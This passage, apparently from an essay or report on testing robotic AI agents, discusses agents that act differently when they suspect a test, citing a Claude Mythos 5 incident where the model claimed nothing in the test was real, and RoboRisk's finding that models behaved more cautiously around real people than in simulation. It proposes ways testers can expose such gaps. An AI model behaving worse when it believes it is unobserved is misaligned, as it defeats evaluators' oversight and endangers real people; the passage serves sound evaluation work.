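An agent may behave well because it knows that someone is testing it, or badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real, as Claude Mythos 5 claimed in Anthropic's recreated incident. In RoboRisk, Zhu and colleagues found what they call the Human-Presence Gap. On the physical robot, some models became overly cautious around people, but they carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. The models may have recognised the simulation or simply responded to different images. Either way, the simulation misrepresented how they behave near people, though here they were more careful in reality.

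Testers can check whether the robot behaves differently when it suspects a test by repeating the detour measurement and changing only the signs of a test, such as the lighting, the wording of the instruction or a statement that the station is real. If the robot accepts a 9-second detour under one set of signs and a 4-second detour under another, neither figure describes how it behaves in general. Telling the robot that the station is real may not work if it doesn't believe the statement. Records from ordinary operation are a useful comparison because the robot has less reason to suspect a test then, and they can include near misses as well as collisions.

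An agent's ability to recognize generated figures also limits what a generated world can reveal about its regard for people. An agent that cares about people and correctly concludes that a figure is generated has no reason to give up 3 seconds for it. Driving through the figure could still build a dangerous habit, but it wouldn't prove indifference to real people. Scenes where the agent is unsure whether a figure is real would be more informative. If it gives a woman 3 extra seconds when it is certain that she is real, it should still give her about 1.5 when it thinks there is a 50% chance that she is. An agent that gives her nothing until it is certain would endanger real people whenever it was in doubt.
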